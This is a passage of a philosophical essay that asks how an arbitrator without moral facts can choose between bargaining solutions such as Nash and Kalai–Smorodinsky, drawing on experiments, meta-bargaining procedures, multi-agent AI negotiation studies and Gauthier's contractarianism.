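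An error theorist can accept all of this as an explanation of why people talk about fairness, since it requires no moral facts. It also helps explain why people would care so much about fairness if there were no such facts.

The models disagree because they put people in different situations. Young's bargainers respond only to their own expected utility and a record of claims, which leads to the Nash division. Vanderschraaf's also find equal gains salient. Bruner's swap roles and count resources, which favours the largest total. Other evolutionary models lead to an even split, including one by Brian Skyrms in which two people each demand 4, 5 or 6 units out of 10. But Skyrms's two people are in identical positions. Debove, Baumard and André (2017), in *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, object that most models of this type equate fairness with equality. In their own model, people can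 leave for a better partner, so what someone can get elsewhere determines their share, and the division is proportional instead of equal.

So an arbitrator has to find out which situation the parties are in before using these models to pick a rule. If Ann could easily find someone else to share a pie with, the model in which people choose their partners might describe her situation best, but it doesn't apply if she and Ben are stuck with each other.

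### What bargainers do in experiments

In 1974, Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen had thirty pairs of people bargain under three sets of conditions, to test Nash's axioms. The agreements fitted symmetry and independence but consistently violated scale invariance. If tokens are worth twice as much to Ann as to Ben, a scale-invariant rule still gives them equal numbers of tokens. People instead tended to give fewer tokens to the person who valued them more, so that both earned similar amounts. (Nalebuff's claim that these agreements came closer to equal sacrifices is hard to reconcile with this. In money terms, equal sacrifices would give Ann more tokens than Ben.)

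Money is an imperfect measure of utility, since people differ in their attitudes to risk. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf avoided this problem in 1979 by having people bargain over lottery tickets for fixed prizes. Someone who either wins a prize or doesn't will want the best chance of winning, whatever their attitude to risk, so the tickets can serve as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. A scale-invariant and symmetric rule would then split the tickets equally, however unequal the prizes. Of the nine results that Nalebuff cites from one of their games, three gave the players exactly equal gains, five came close to that, and the ninth was near the utilitarian outcome.

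Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, note that in this line of experiments, bargainers' tendency towards equal payoffs seems to depend on what they know about each other's payoffs. This is awkward for Nash's framework, because learning the size of the other person's prize changes neither the feasible set nor the baseline. A defender can reply that people who care about equality want something besides their own prize, so the tickets don't fully measure their utilities. That reply saves the axiom, but it means an arbitrator can't work out the parties' utilities from the prizes alone.

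Navarro and Veszteg ran the most thorough of these tests, with 102 participants in Paris and 108 in Tokyo. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 imaginary hens, whose eggs they could sell for real money. They could chat and make any offers they liked. The experimenters used twelve versions of the task, varying the number of eggs each hen laid, the taxes on each farm and the number of hens each person would get without an agreement.

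When the two farms were identical, 94 of 105 pairs split the hens equally. When one person's hens laid twice as many eggs, the most common agreement gave that person 50 hens and the other 100, so both earned the same. Overall, 99 per cent of agreements divided all the hens. Taxes that removed only options people weren't choosing made little difference, as independence requires. Taxes that removed the usual agreement generally hurt the taxed person, as individual monotonicity requires. The two axioms are compatible here because these bargainers did not follow scale invariance.

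The next table shows how often agreements matched each rule. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some rules sometimes give the same division. "Equal division" means equal payoffs regardless of the baseline. "Deal-me-out" also means equal payoffs, unless this would leave someone below their baseline. That person then gets their baseline and the other gets the rest.

| Rule | Share of agreements matched | Average distance from agreements |
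|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 45.5% | 20.6 |
| Deal-me-out | 43.0% | 11.7 |
| Nash | 27.7% | 17.3 |
| Egalitarian | 24.4% | 15.2 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 12.7% | 17.3 |

Most surprisingly, about 15 per cent of agreements left someone with less than their baseline, the amount they would have got by walking out. In the two versions where equal payoffs would leave the better-placed person 17 per cent below their baseline, 32 per cent of agreements were equal. That share fell to about 19 per cent where the shortfall was 44 per cent, and to zero where it was 62 per cent. In most versions, a guaranteed extra hen raised a person's share by only about a tenth of a hen, whereas the Nash rule would raise it by half a hen when there are no taxes. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position*, call such restraint a recurring puzzle in bargaining experiments.

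Some people therefore seem willing to pay for equality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice and Empirical Moral Psychology* mentions this kind of evidence as a reason for philosophers to read empirical work, because it bears on whether we can realistically expect people to act on anything but self-interest. But those who gave up money may also have been responding to pressure. In about half of the agreements that left someone below their baseline, the worse-placed person had opened by proposing equal payoffs and refused to accept less. The better-placed person could still have earned more by leaving, but they may have wanted to avoid a quarrel, and only a few euros were at stake.

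Navarro and Veszteg also looked for stable differences in bargaining power between individuals. After allowing for the features of each task, they found that an advantage of more than ten hens out of 150 was extremely rare. This gives an arbitrator some reason not to assign Ann a larger weight just because she might be a better bargainer.

*Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining* (Larsen, Keniston and colleagues, 2021) examines sequences of offers outside the laboratory, in seven settings that include used cars, rickshaw rides, injury claims and international tariffs. People favoured offers halfway between the two most recent ones. If Ann demands 0.8 of the pie and Ben offers her 0.4, the next offer would often give her 0.6. This pattern can be an equilibrium, but Larsen and colleagues stress that many other patterns can be too. The result also depends on the opening offers, so an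 arbitrator who adopted this rule would encourage Ann to demand 0.95 instead of 0.8.

### What onlookers call fair

Bargainers have a stake in the outcome, so their agreements may not show what they think is fair. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, instead asked people to divide goods between two strangers. In their best-known question, Jones and Smith are to share twelve grapefruit and twelve avocados, and both care only about a certain vitamin. Jones gets 100 milligrams of it from each grapefruit and none from avocados. Smith gets 50 milligrams from each grapefruit and each avocado.

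Smith should clearly have the avocados, so the dispute is about the grapefruit. If neither gets anything without an agreement, the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules give Jones eight grapefruit and Smith four, so each gets 800 milligrams of the vitamin. The Nash and utilitarian rules give Jones all twelve, which leaves Smith with half as much of the vitamin as Jones. Of 163 respondents, 82 per cent chose the eight–four split and 2 per cent chose to give Jones all the grapefruit.

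In another version, the figures represented tastes instead of needs. Jones would pay a dollar a pound for grapefruit and detested avocados, while Smith would pay fifty cents a pound for either. Only 28 per cent of 122 respondents equalised the benefits, and 35 per cent gave Jones all the grapefruit.

This is direct evidence that many people are not welfarists. Both versions have the same pattern of benefits, yet people treated a need for vitamins differently from a liking for grapefruit. A welfarist could reply that milligrams and dollars are not von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, so the two versions may not be the same bargaining problem. But respondents had firm opinions about the vitamins without knowing anything about anyone's attitude to gambling. Many people would agree with Ben that his hunger should count for more than timidity would.

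People's judgements also depend on whether they think the parties are bargaining. Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025), in *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, asked people for the morally best way to split a fixed amount between two parties, one of whom had an advantage. In one study the parties negotiated through a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and in another they could trade with a third party. In both, respondents overwhelmingly favoured the party with the advantage, and standard bargaining models predicted their answers closely. When the money was a donation, so that the advantage gave no leverage, respondents instead favoured equality or the worse-off party.

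The preprint, *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral intuitions about resource divisions*, reports 887 participants, and *Hard bargains and even splits* reports the same pattern among 6,304 people in nine countries. Le Pargneux and Cushman found something similar in five experiments with 3,025 people in the United States. When a task was unpleasant but would benefit both parties, respondents thought it less appropriate for the weaker party to refuse it, or to ask the other to do it, than for the stronger party.

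These respondents gave more weight to bargaining power than many of the farm owners in Paris and Tokyo. This may be because the farm owners knew the experimenters had assigned the better positions at random, so a good position may have looked more like a gift than a source of leverage. If so, people who agree about negotiations and about donations could still disagree about a case that resembles both.

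Even a single task can divide people. In *Modeling fairness judgments of splits between multiple parties*, 378 participants used a slider to choose fair divisions among 2 to 18 people. Proportional division best fitted about half of the participants, equal net gains about 40 per cent, and equal shares fewer than 10 per cent. (The paper calls equal net gains the Nash bargaining solution. The two coincide when people divide money and value it in proportion to the amount, but not in disputes like Ann and Ben's.)

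### What acceptance can justify

Yaari and Bar-Hillel think that a theory of distributive justice should be defensible against the judgements people actually make. Someone who believes in moral facts could treat agreement in these judgements as evidence of those facts. An error theorist can't, because on that view there are no moral facts. For the error theorist, the finding that 82 per cent of respondents equalised the vitamins is evidence only about those respondents and perhaps people like them.

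An arbitrator can still use that information to predict which rulings people will sign and keep. It can also point to reasons of the kind that Jaquet's error theory does not reject. If nearly every Ann in town claims two thirds, Ben has reason to claim a third simply because he wants some pie. Someone who is willing to give up some of their own gain for equality has a reason to accept an equal division even when walking out would earn them more.

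But suppose Ben claims his third today and asks the arbitrator to help introduce even splits next year. He hasn't miscalculated, and he already knows the convention, so the arbitrator would tell him nothing new by replying that everyone else accepts two thirds. The stability results don't refute him either. They show how many people in his position would have to start claiming a half before the custom changed, which is a practical difficulty and might even help him plan.

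A conventionalist could answer that the only justification a rule can have is that people accept it. If there are no moral facts, no rule has a deeper foundation, so Ben can't complain that the town's rule lacks one when his own rule lacks it too. This is a good answer to someone who rejects a convention merely because it is a convention. It also works for a group whose members all accept the same rule, since the arbitrator owes none of them a further reason.

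The answer is weaker against Ben, because he doesn't accept the rule. Other people's acceptance of it gives him a reason to follow it only if he needs to deal with them, wants their approval or cares about fitting in. Most people want such things, so the conventionalist will often be right in practice. If Ben wants none of them, the arbitrator would have to add the moral premise that a minority ought to go along with the majority.

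There may also be no rule that is accepted as widely as the conventionalist needs. No rule matched even half of the agreements in Paris and Tokyo. And because the findings differ for negotiations and donations, an arbitrator who wants to follow common opinion has to decide which of the two a case is. Ann's tolerance for risk is an advantage in a negotiation, so she will say that she and Ben are negotiating, while Ben will say that the pie was donated to them.

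Ann and Ben may not even share a convention. Ann could come from a town that settled on two thirds, and Ben from one that settled on halves because its first ten deals went differently. Each would then be following a rule that everyone at home accepts, and would expect the other to give way.

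## Settling a disagreement about which solution to use

Ann and Ben could argue about rules instead of shares. But if they care only about pie, Ann will defend the Nash rule and Ben the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, and they will still be arguing over the same 5 per cent of the pie.

Researchers in the small literature on "meta-bargaining" study whether bargaining can settle this dispute too. Each party names a bargaining solution, and a procedure derives an outcome from the two. Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012), in *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, describe the rival solutions as different notions of fairness, but the procedures work just as well for parties who name whichever solution gives them more.

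### Capping what each party can claim

Van Damme (1986) introduced the idea in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*. Applied to Ann and Ben, the procedure works like this:

1. Ann names the Nash rule, which gives her a utility of 0.667. Ben names the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives him a utility of 0.618, or 0.382 of the pie. Together they have claimed about 105 per cent of the pie.
2. They discard every outcome that gives either of them more than they have just claimed, and each applies their own rule to what remains.
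3. Ann's claim stays the same, because the Nash rule satisfies independence and the outcome it chose is still available. Ben's claim changes. The most that Ann can get has fallen from 1 to 0.667, and the most that Ben can get has fallen further, from 1 to 0.618, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now gives Ann 0.644.
4. They discard outcomes again and repeat. Ben's rule gives Ann 0.656 in the next round and 0.661 in the one after that, and the figure keeps approaching 0.667.

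Ben therefore ends up with the Nash division even though he never proposed it. The Nash rule can protect him too. If he had named it and Ann had named relative utilitarianism, her claim would have dropped from 0.75 to 0.667 after one round.

In van Damme's model, each party can name any rule that satisfies Pareto optimality, scale invariance, symmetry and risk sensitivity (a party must not end up worse off when its opponent becomes more risk-averse). The Nash rule is the only one of these rules for which both parties naming it is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem.

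This gives a self-interested person a new reason to adopt a rule that satisfies independence, because people whose rules violate it end up giving way to people whose rules satisfy it. Ann can accept this reason without thinking that independence is a reasonable condition on a fair arbitrator.

But the result depends heavily on which rules the parties may name. The utilitarian rule also satisfies independence, and van Damme excludes it only because it isn't scale invariant. If Ann could name it, she would claim 0.75 in every round, and Ben could do no better than accept the remaining 0.25. If both named it, neither would gain by switching, so the Nash rule would no longer be the only equilibrium. Bruner's farmers settled their conflicts in much the same way as van Damme's bargainers, but the stable rule among them was the utilitarian one.

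Ben's favourite division isn't available either. He wants half the pie, because he thinks his dislike of risk shouldn't reduce his share. But risk sensitivity bars him from naming a rule under which he would gain by becoming more risk-averse, and scale invariance and symmetry rule out other ways of favouring him. Since he has already objected to the conditions a rule must meet to enter the contest, he could reasonably refuse to take part.

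The procedure can also waste some of the pie. If Ann names the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and Ben names the Nash rule, each has named the rule that gives them less. Their claims are compatible, so each gets what they claimed, and almost 5 per cent of the pie goes to no one. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) notes that van Damme's procedure violates Pareto optimality, and modifies it to avoid this without changing the conclusion about the Nash rule.

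### Other procedures, other winners

Ben can find a procedure that favours his own rule. According to *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003), the economist Youngsub Chun modified van Damme's procedure in 1988 so that only the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is optimal. In *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* (1997), Naeve-Steinweg then modified Chun's procedure so that only the egalitarian rule is an equilibrium in every problem.

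A defender of the Nash rule might hope that it wins under the more natural procedures. *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel 2002) removes van Damme's restriction on which rules the parties may name, allows any number of parties, and still arrives at the Nash rule. This answers the complaint about that restriction. But Trockel's result must depend on a different way of turning the parties' choices into an outcome, because two utilitarians would be in equilibrium under van Damme's procedure.

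It's also hard to say which procedures are natural. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014), in *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*, study negotiations in which people can revise their claims to reach a compromise or press them in a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. The outcome is the Nash solution if no revisions are allowed and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution if all are. Real negotiations involve both revisions and final offers. In Echenique and Núñez (2026), *Compromise by “multimatum”*, the parties take turns proposing sets of options from which the other must choose, which leads to another compromise rule, based on a common numerical scale for their preferences.

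So Ann will recommend van Damme's procedure and Ben will recommend Chun's, just as she preferred alternating offers and he preferred the auction. They could look for another procedure to choose between these two, but they have no reason to expect the disagreement to end unless something makes the stakes smaller at each step.

### Raising the baseline

One way to reduce the stakes is for the parties to guarantee what they already agree on. Both rules give Ann at least 0.618 of the pie and Ben at least a third, so Ann and Ben could promise each other these amounts even if the rest of the talks fail. They would then treat these amounts as the new baseline and apply their rules again to the small slice that remains.

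*A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) analyses a procedure of this type for two parties who favour different solutions. The baseline improves at every stage and converges to a Pareto-optimal outcome. Diffractor suggested a similar process for when the ROSE method selects several outcomes and the parties disagree about which to choose. They would bargain over the choice, then over any remaining disagreement, with a better baseline each time. Diffractor expects the baseline to approach the Pareto-optimal outcomes so quickly that the parties could stop after ten rounds and lose almost nothing, but has not proved this. It is also unclear how the baseline should work with more than two parties.

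In the table, Ben names the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and Ann names one of three others. Each cell gives Ann's share under her own rule, followed by her share under Ben's.

| Ann names | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 / 0.618 | 0.643 / 0.643 | 0.643 / 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Relative utilitarian | 0.750 / 0.618 | 0.688 / 0.686 | 0.687 / 0.687 | 0.687 |
| Utilitarian | 0.750 / 0.618 | 0.750 / 0.686 | 0.750 / 0.718 | 0.750 |

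The stakes do shrink. In the top row, the gap between the two rules falls from 5 per cent of the pie to less than a thousandth of 1 per cent after a single round. Trockel (2005), in *In What Sense Is the Nash Solution Fair?*, explains that the Nash rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and several others give the same outcome when the edge of the feasible set is a straight line. Any short piece of a smooth curve is nearly straight, so once the parties are bargaining over a small slice, it hardly matters which of these rules they use.

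The starting rules still matter. The limit is 0.643 if Ann names the Nash rule and 0.687 if she names relative utilitarianism. By the time the two rules agree, the earlier rounds have already determined most of the outcome. Ann does best with relative utilitarianism, which ignores the baseline, so its proposal never moves toward Ben's, while the proposal from Ben's rule moves a little closer to hers in each round. The Nash rule's proposal stayed fixed when each round lowered the most anyone could claim, but it moves toward the other side's when each round raises the least anyone can get.

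The stakes may not shrink at all if both parties name rules that ignore the baseline. Suppose Ann names the utilitarian rule and Ben names the same rule with his utility numbers doubled, which gives him the whole pie. Ann is promised nothing and Ben a quarter, and every later round repeats the first.

A commenter asked Diffractor what would stop one obstinate player from holding out for everything. If Ann's rule were that Ann gets the whole pie, the baseline would rise only for her, and in the limit she would get all of it. Diffractor replied that nobody can prevent others from being obstinate, but you can act so that they don't gain from it. For example, Ben might think that 0.618 is a fair share for Ann. If she insists on the Nash rule, he could agree to take his third of the pie on condition that she gets only 0.61 and they throw the rest away. Both would still do far better than with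 no deal, but Ann would have done slightly better by accepting Ben's rule.

### When learning agents follow different rules

Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when nobody has arranged a procedure in advance. They had in mind companies that separately train AI systems to negotiate for them, so two systems that meet might apply incompatible standards for a reasonable agreement.

One of their games repeats the choice described earlier between outcomes worth (4, 1) and (2, 2), where the players get nothing if they choose differently. In the other, a red player and a blue player move around a grid and collect coins. They can pick up some coins only by stepping on them together, and these produce the largest total reward but benefit one player more. Each player can also pick up coins of its own colour without the other's help. A rule that gives weight to equality lets the less favoured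 player take some coins of its own colour as compensation.

The researchers gave some agents a welfare function that adds up the two players' rewards, and others one that subtracts a penalty for inequality from this total. Each agent cooperates according to its own function and punishes a partner that seems to be cheating. The table gives the coin game results for pairs of agents trained separately. A score of 1 means the pair did as well as possible on at least one of the two functions, and 0 means cooperation failed.

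| First player accepts | Second accepts total only | Second accepts equality only | Second accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Following different rules was disastrous when each player's rule favoured itself (0.12), but did almost no harm when each player's rule favoured its partner (0.92). This is probably because the players' claims are incompatible only in the first case. There, the less favoured player takes its compensation, and the other treats this as cheating and retaliates. In the second case neither player has anything to punish, just as Ann and Ben's claims were compatible when each named the other's preferred rule. If this is right, disagreement about fairness is much more dangerous when each side's rule favours itself.

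Leaving out the welfare function didn't solve the problem. Stastny and colleagues also trained agents with a method that includes no explicit fairness criterion and accounts only for how the other player will learn. In the repeated choice between (4, 1) and (2, 2), different training runs settled on different outcomes, and agents from different runs failed to cooperate with each other. The same method worked well in the prisoner's dilemma, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate.

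One proposed remedy is to give an agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. Before punishing its partner, the agent checks whether the partner is following another function in the set. If so, it picks again from the set instead of retaliating. Making the second player flexible raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.69, and making the first player flexible raised it to 0.91.

But flexible agents are easy to exploit, because an agent that accepts either function ends up following its partner's if the partner accepts only one. Stastny and colleagues also derive a limit on what agents can achieve without this weakness. If each agent's behaviour is a best response to a partner who follows the same rule, then when agents with conflicting rules meet, neither can get more than the smaller of the two amounts that the rules would give it. For Ann and Ben, these amounts are 0.618 of the pie for her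 and a third for him, the same amounts they promised each other in the first round of the procedure that raises the baseline. Any procedure that then shares out the remaining slice gives someone a reason to name a more demanding rule, as Ann did when she switched from Nash to relative utilitarianism.

These are early results from simple games in which the agents knew each other's rewards, chose from a short list of functions the researchers had written, and couldn't discuss their disagreement. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to deliberate about which bargaining axioms to adopt. That might help agents who disagree because they haven't thought about the axioms, but it would help less with agents who, like Ann and Ben, have thought about them and want different things.

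### Choosing a rule without talking

In some situations the parties can't use any procedure. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) considers agents in parts of the universe so far apart that they can never communicate. If they reason alike, one agent's decision to help the others is evidence that the others are deciding to help too, so all of them might benefit from taking each other's values into account. But each has to work out alone which compromise to aim for.

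Treutlein shows that they can reach a Pareto-optimal outcome only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities. Suppose that Ann and Ben each control some resources. At the margin, Ann gives up two units of her own utility to provide Ben with one, while Ben gives up one unit to provide Ann with one. If each provided the other with one unit less, Ben would be no worse off and Ann would gain one unit overall. Such gains are unavailable only when both trade off their utilities at the same rate.

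The simplest way to get a common exchange rate is to normalize everyone's utility and add up the results, as Caspar Oesterheld suggested in 2017. Treutlein objects that this can leave some agents worse off than they would be without a compromise. Ann was worse off under the utilitarian rule when she could take 0.8 of the pie alone, even though both utilities ran from 0 for no pie to 1 for the whole pie. A scale that starts at the baseline avoids the problem here, and relative utilitarianism would give her 0.95. But choosing that scale is also a choice about how to divide the gains from cooperation, and Treutlein thinks the parties should make that choice explicitly, by picking a bargaining solution.

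Treutlein reviews the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions and concludes that the Nash solution could be a relevant Schelling point (focal point), because plausible axioms make a solution stand out. Schelling himself thought the Nash solution might play this coordinating role. Treutlein claims no more than this. With many agents, some may do better by leaving the Nash compromise and cooperating among themselves. It's also unclear what the baseline should be when there are no talks that could fail.

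### Whether being focal is enough

Treutlein's argument requires only that the axioms be well known, whereas an arbitrator who cites independence normally needs Ben to accept it. If the Nash solution is focal, Ben has reason to choose the Nash division even if he thinks independence is a bad axiom, because he expects Ann to choose it. Any other rule would work equally well if people expected each other to use it, as with the conventions that towns reached without deliberating.

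This makes one kind of arbitrariness harmless. If two people want only to pick the same rule, it doesn't matter that their choice is groundless, since neither would have been better off with a different one. Agents who can't communicate are in nearly the same position even when their interests conflict, because none of them can argue for another rule, and an agent who doesn't use the focal rule risks losing the benefits of cooperation.

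Ann and Ben have more to argue about, but even they would each lose much less by giving way than by failing to agree. Ben's utility is 0.577 under the Nash rule and 0.618 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. If he thinks that insisting on his own rule has more than a 6.6 per cent chance of ending the talks, he does better to accept Ann's. For Ann, the threshold is 7.3 per cent. So if either rule were clearly focal, the person who preferred the other would usually have a good reason to accept it.

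That reason doesn't determine which rule should be focal, and unlike agents who can't communicate, they can try to change which one is. As with the town's convention, Ben can accept the Nash division today and still campaign to use the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule next time.

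## Justifying the choice without appeal to moral facts

Ben will need arguments for his campaign, and Ann will need arguments against it. If there are no moral facts, neither can settle the matter by calling the other's rule unfair. But they can still point out what the other person would get from a rule, what they would lose by continuing to argue, what other people expect, and whether the other person is being consistent. They can even appeal to each other's sense of fairness, because people can want to be fair whether or not there are facts about fairness. Such reasons can clearly persuade people to accept some rule, but it is harder to see how they could single one out.

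### Deriving justice from self-interest

In *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality* (1979), Gauthier argues that people who care only about satisfying their own preferences would agree to limits on how they pursue them. He assumes only that rational people maximise their own expected utility. If someone greedily takes the largest piece of cake, we might tell her that deep down she prefers to consider the others, or that reason requires her to count everyone's preferences along with her own. Gauthier thinks both replies rely on the morality they are meant to support.

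In his main example, factories discharge waste into the air because that is cheapest for each of them, although together they lose more from the pollution than they save. Suppose the only factories are a mill and a tannery. Clean disposal would cost the mill an extra $30,000 and the tannery an extra $60,000. The tannery's smoke costs the mill $90,000, and the mill's smoke costs the tannery $40,000. If both clean up, the mill gains $60,000 and the tannery loses $20,000, so the mill has to pay the tannery to take part. Any payment between $20,000 and $60,000 leaves both better off than if they both pollute.

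Gauthier's argument for one particular payment goes like this:

1. Each party's gain could range from nothing to the most it could get while leaving the other barely better off. For both factories, that range is from $0 to $40,000. A party's concession is the fraction of the range that it gives up.
2. In any agreement, someone makes the largest concession. That concession is as small as possible when the mill pays $40,000 and both factories concede half.
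3. They can't agree unless at least one of them concedes half or more. If it were irrational for the mill to concede half, it would be irrational for the tannery too, since the same policy is rational for everyone. They could then never agree, although both would gain from agreeing. So it must be rational for each to concede half.
4. Neither has to concede more than half to reach an agreement, so it isn't rational to concede more.

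In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier called this rule minimax relative concession. For two parties it is the same as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, so Ann and Ben would each concede 38 per cent of their range.

The third step assumes that rational parties follow the same policy, which is close to the symmetry that Thrasher denies we can get from rationality. The argument also depends on how we measure concessions. Ben could measure them in pie, in which case he gives up 62 per cent under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and Ann gives up 38 per cent. If we replace "fraction of the range" with "fraction of the pie" throughout, the same four steps lead to an even split. Gauthier could reply that rational people care about utility, not pie. But it doesn't follow that a tenth of Ann's range and a tenth of Ben's are equal concessions, because their utilities only represent how each of them ranks their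 own prospects.

Gauthier, who is not an error theorist, thinks his rule captures justice because nobody who follows it gains by making someone else concede more than anyone needs to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anita Superson observes that he answers only the sceptic who asks why they should be moral, not the one who denies that any moral statement is true. The second sceptic could accept all four steps. If moral obligations must give us reasons that don't depend on what we want, as Jaquet holds, then Gauthier has derived a useful constraint on behaviour but no moral obligations.

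According to Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, Gauthier stopped defending the 1986 version of his theory in 1993 and gradually replaced bargainers with people who deliberate about how to cooperate. Moehler (2010), in *The (Stabilized) Nash Bargaining Solution as a Principle of Distributive Justice*, cites a 1993 essay in which Gauthier says that justifying his rule mainly requires showing that it coincides with the Nash solution in the circumstances of the social contract. The two coincide for the mill and the tannery, which can pay each other, but not for Ann and Ben, so this defence works only if the social contract is more like the factories' dispute than like the division of the pie.

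Uzan-Milofsky objects that Gauthier assumes his moral standards instead of deriving them. Gauthier counts people as fully rational only if they pursue mutual advantage, which Uzan-Milofsky argues amounts to giving them equal bargaining power. An error theorist can't simply stipulate that, because Ann may be perfectly good at getting what she wants without being fully rational in Gauthier's sense.

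### Morality as a useful fiction

Richard Joyce, from whom Jaquet borrows an account of reasons, is an error theorist who wants to keep moral thinking. We often fail to do what is good for us because we are weak-willed. Thinking of an action as something that simply must be done helps us to do it, and Joyce thinks this generally benefits us because moral behaviour encourages cooperation. Abolitionists would give up moral talk altogether, and conservationists would keep their moral beliefs except when doing philosophy. Joyce instead recommends fictionalism, on which people would only make believe that some actions are wrong, and so keep much of the motivation without the false beliefs.

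An arbitrator could use a shared pretence. If Ann and Ben both pretend that the Nash division is fair, they may find it easier to keep to it when one of them is tempted to take more pie.

People who treat morality as a useful fiction would still have to decide which fiction to adopt, and one critic of fictionalism argues that the usual descriptions of the view skip this decision. According to the critic, the only reason to adopt a moral fiction is that it serves our preferences, so we should adopt whichever one serves them best, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if that were the morality we already had. A fiction also works best when a whole society adopts it, and each member has to benefit. The critic concludes that the fiction would be a contract for mutual advantage much like Gauthier's, and that it would leave out duties to people who can't return a benefit. Joyce, by contrast,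 had hoped to show that life could go on much as before without belief in moral facts.

A fictionalist can reply that familiar moral thoughts motivate us best and that new ones would be hard to learn. The critic answers that people would only have to drop some old duties, many of which they find burdensome, and could leave those duties out of their children's upbringing. How far people could change is an empirical question.

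But even a fictionalist who wins that argument can't help Ann and Ben choose a rule. Ann benefits most from the fiction that the Nash rule is fair, and Ben from the fiction that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is, so if they have to adopt a fiction together, they have another bargaining problem.

### How far mutual benefit goes

The simplest argument to give Ben is that he will be better off with a deal than without one. This is true, requires no moral premise, and gives him a reason to sign, but it would also be true if the deal gave him one crumb. The mill could likewise defend any payment above $20,000 by pointing out that the tannery would gain, and the tannery could defend any payment below $60,000 by pointing out that the mill would gain.

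The argument becomes more useful if we compare a ruling with haggling instead of with no deal. Suppose Ann and Ben both expect haggling to lead to the Nash division, but with a 10 per cent chance that the talks collapse. Haggling is then worth 0.6 to Ann and 0.52 to Ben, and both would do better with any ruling that gives Ann between 0.6 and 0.73 of the pie. That range excludes an even split and the 0.75 that relative utilitarianism recommends, but it includes the divisions recommended by both of the rules they are arguing about.

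If the chance of collapse is only 5 per cent, haggling is worth 0.633 to Ann, so she would reject the Kalai–Smorodinsky ruling but accept the Nash one. Mutual benefit is then enough to choose between the two rules, but only because Ann and Ben already expect haggling to end at the Nash division. If they expected it to end at the Kalai–Smorodinsky division, Ben would reject the Nash ruling.

### If nothing is unfair

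An error theorist might try to dismiss the problem. If nothing is unfair, no choice of rule is, and Ben's complaint that the Nash rule is arbitrary doesn't identify a moral defect in it.

This is correct and a good answer to someone who thinks a groundless choice must wrong somebody. But Ben can still complain, without mentioning morality, that a rule depends on how someone wrote down his utility, or that the arbitrator's reason for it appeals only to Ann. And if nothing is unfair, Ann can't defend her rule as the fair one either.

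The parties may also want shared reasons. Someone who signs only because their position is weak will probably try to reopen the deal when it improves. Uzan-Milofsky, following Sugden, lists several attractions of basing a society's rules on agreement, including that people can cooperate without first agreeing on what is good and can justify the rules to each member in terms that the member accepts. An error theorist can treat the wish for such a justification as a desire that many people happen to have. If Ann has this desire, "I get more this way" may give her a reason to like the Nash rule, but it won't satisfy her as a defence of it.

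Wanting shared reasons doesn't guarantee that there are any, though. Ann can cite Nash's axioms and Ben can cite Kalai and Smorodinsky's, and neither set of axioms refers to who gains. Each offers the other the right general kind of reason, but each can understand the other's reason without being persuaded by it.

### What bargainers have already accepted

Perhaps people who enter a bargain accept its axioms, just as people who sit down to play chess accept that bishops move diagonally. If so, Ben can't reject independence without ceasing to bargain.

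Anyone who bargains is plausibly committed to the weakest conditions. People bargain in order to gain, so they can hardly object to a rule that never leaves them below their baseline. They will usually want to avoid waste too, although Ben had a reason to throw some pie away when Ann was obstinate. But people can bargain without any view about what should happen when someone removes an option they didn't choose. The pairs who divided hens in Paris and Tokyo regularly violated scale invariance, yet they were clearly bargaining.

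Explicitly agreeing to a rule is different, because if Ben has signed a contract that names the Nash rule, he may have to follow it to avoid a lawsuit or keep a reputation he needs. But Gauthier's agreement is hypothetical, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Ronald Dworkin's objection that a hypothetical agreement isn't an agreement at all. Gauthier replies that the thought experiment is a way to discover what rationality requires. If so, it supports his rule only if rationality already selects that rule, which Ben doubts.

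Gauthier also has to explain why people would keep an agreement. Once the mill has paid and cleaned up, the tannery could save $60,000 by going back to polluting. David Hume's "sensible knave" thinks this way, observing the general rule of honesty but taking advantage of the exceptions. Gauthier answers that both factories benefit only if each can expect the other to comply, so complying is rational too. But the tannery benefits from being expected to comply, and it would benefit even more if it then didn't. In 1986 Gauthier added that others would notice if people only pretended to be willing to comply, which gives people a reason to become genuinely disposed to keep their agreements. Many philosophers doubt that this makes it rational to act on the disposition when cheating would benefit them more. Even if it does, it would seem to give the tannery a reason to keep a deal at $30,000 as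 well as one at $40,000, so it doesn't help to choose the payment.

Consistency can commit people to more than they expected. If Ben relied on independence in his last dispute, Ann can fairly ask why he rejects it now. He may then have to give up one of the two arguments, but he can choose which.

### Whether moral facts would help

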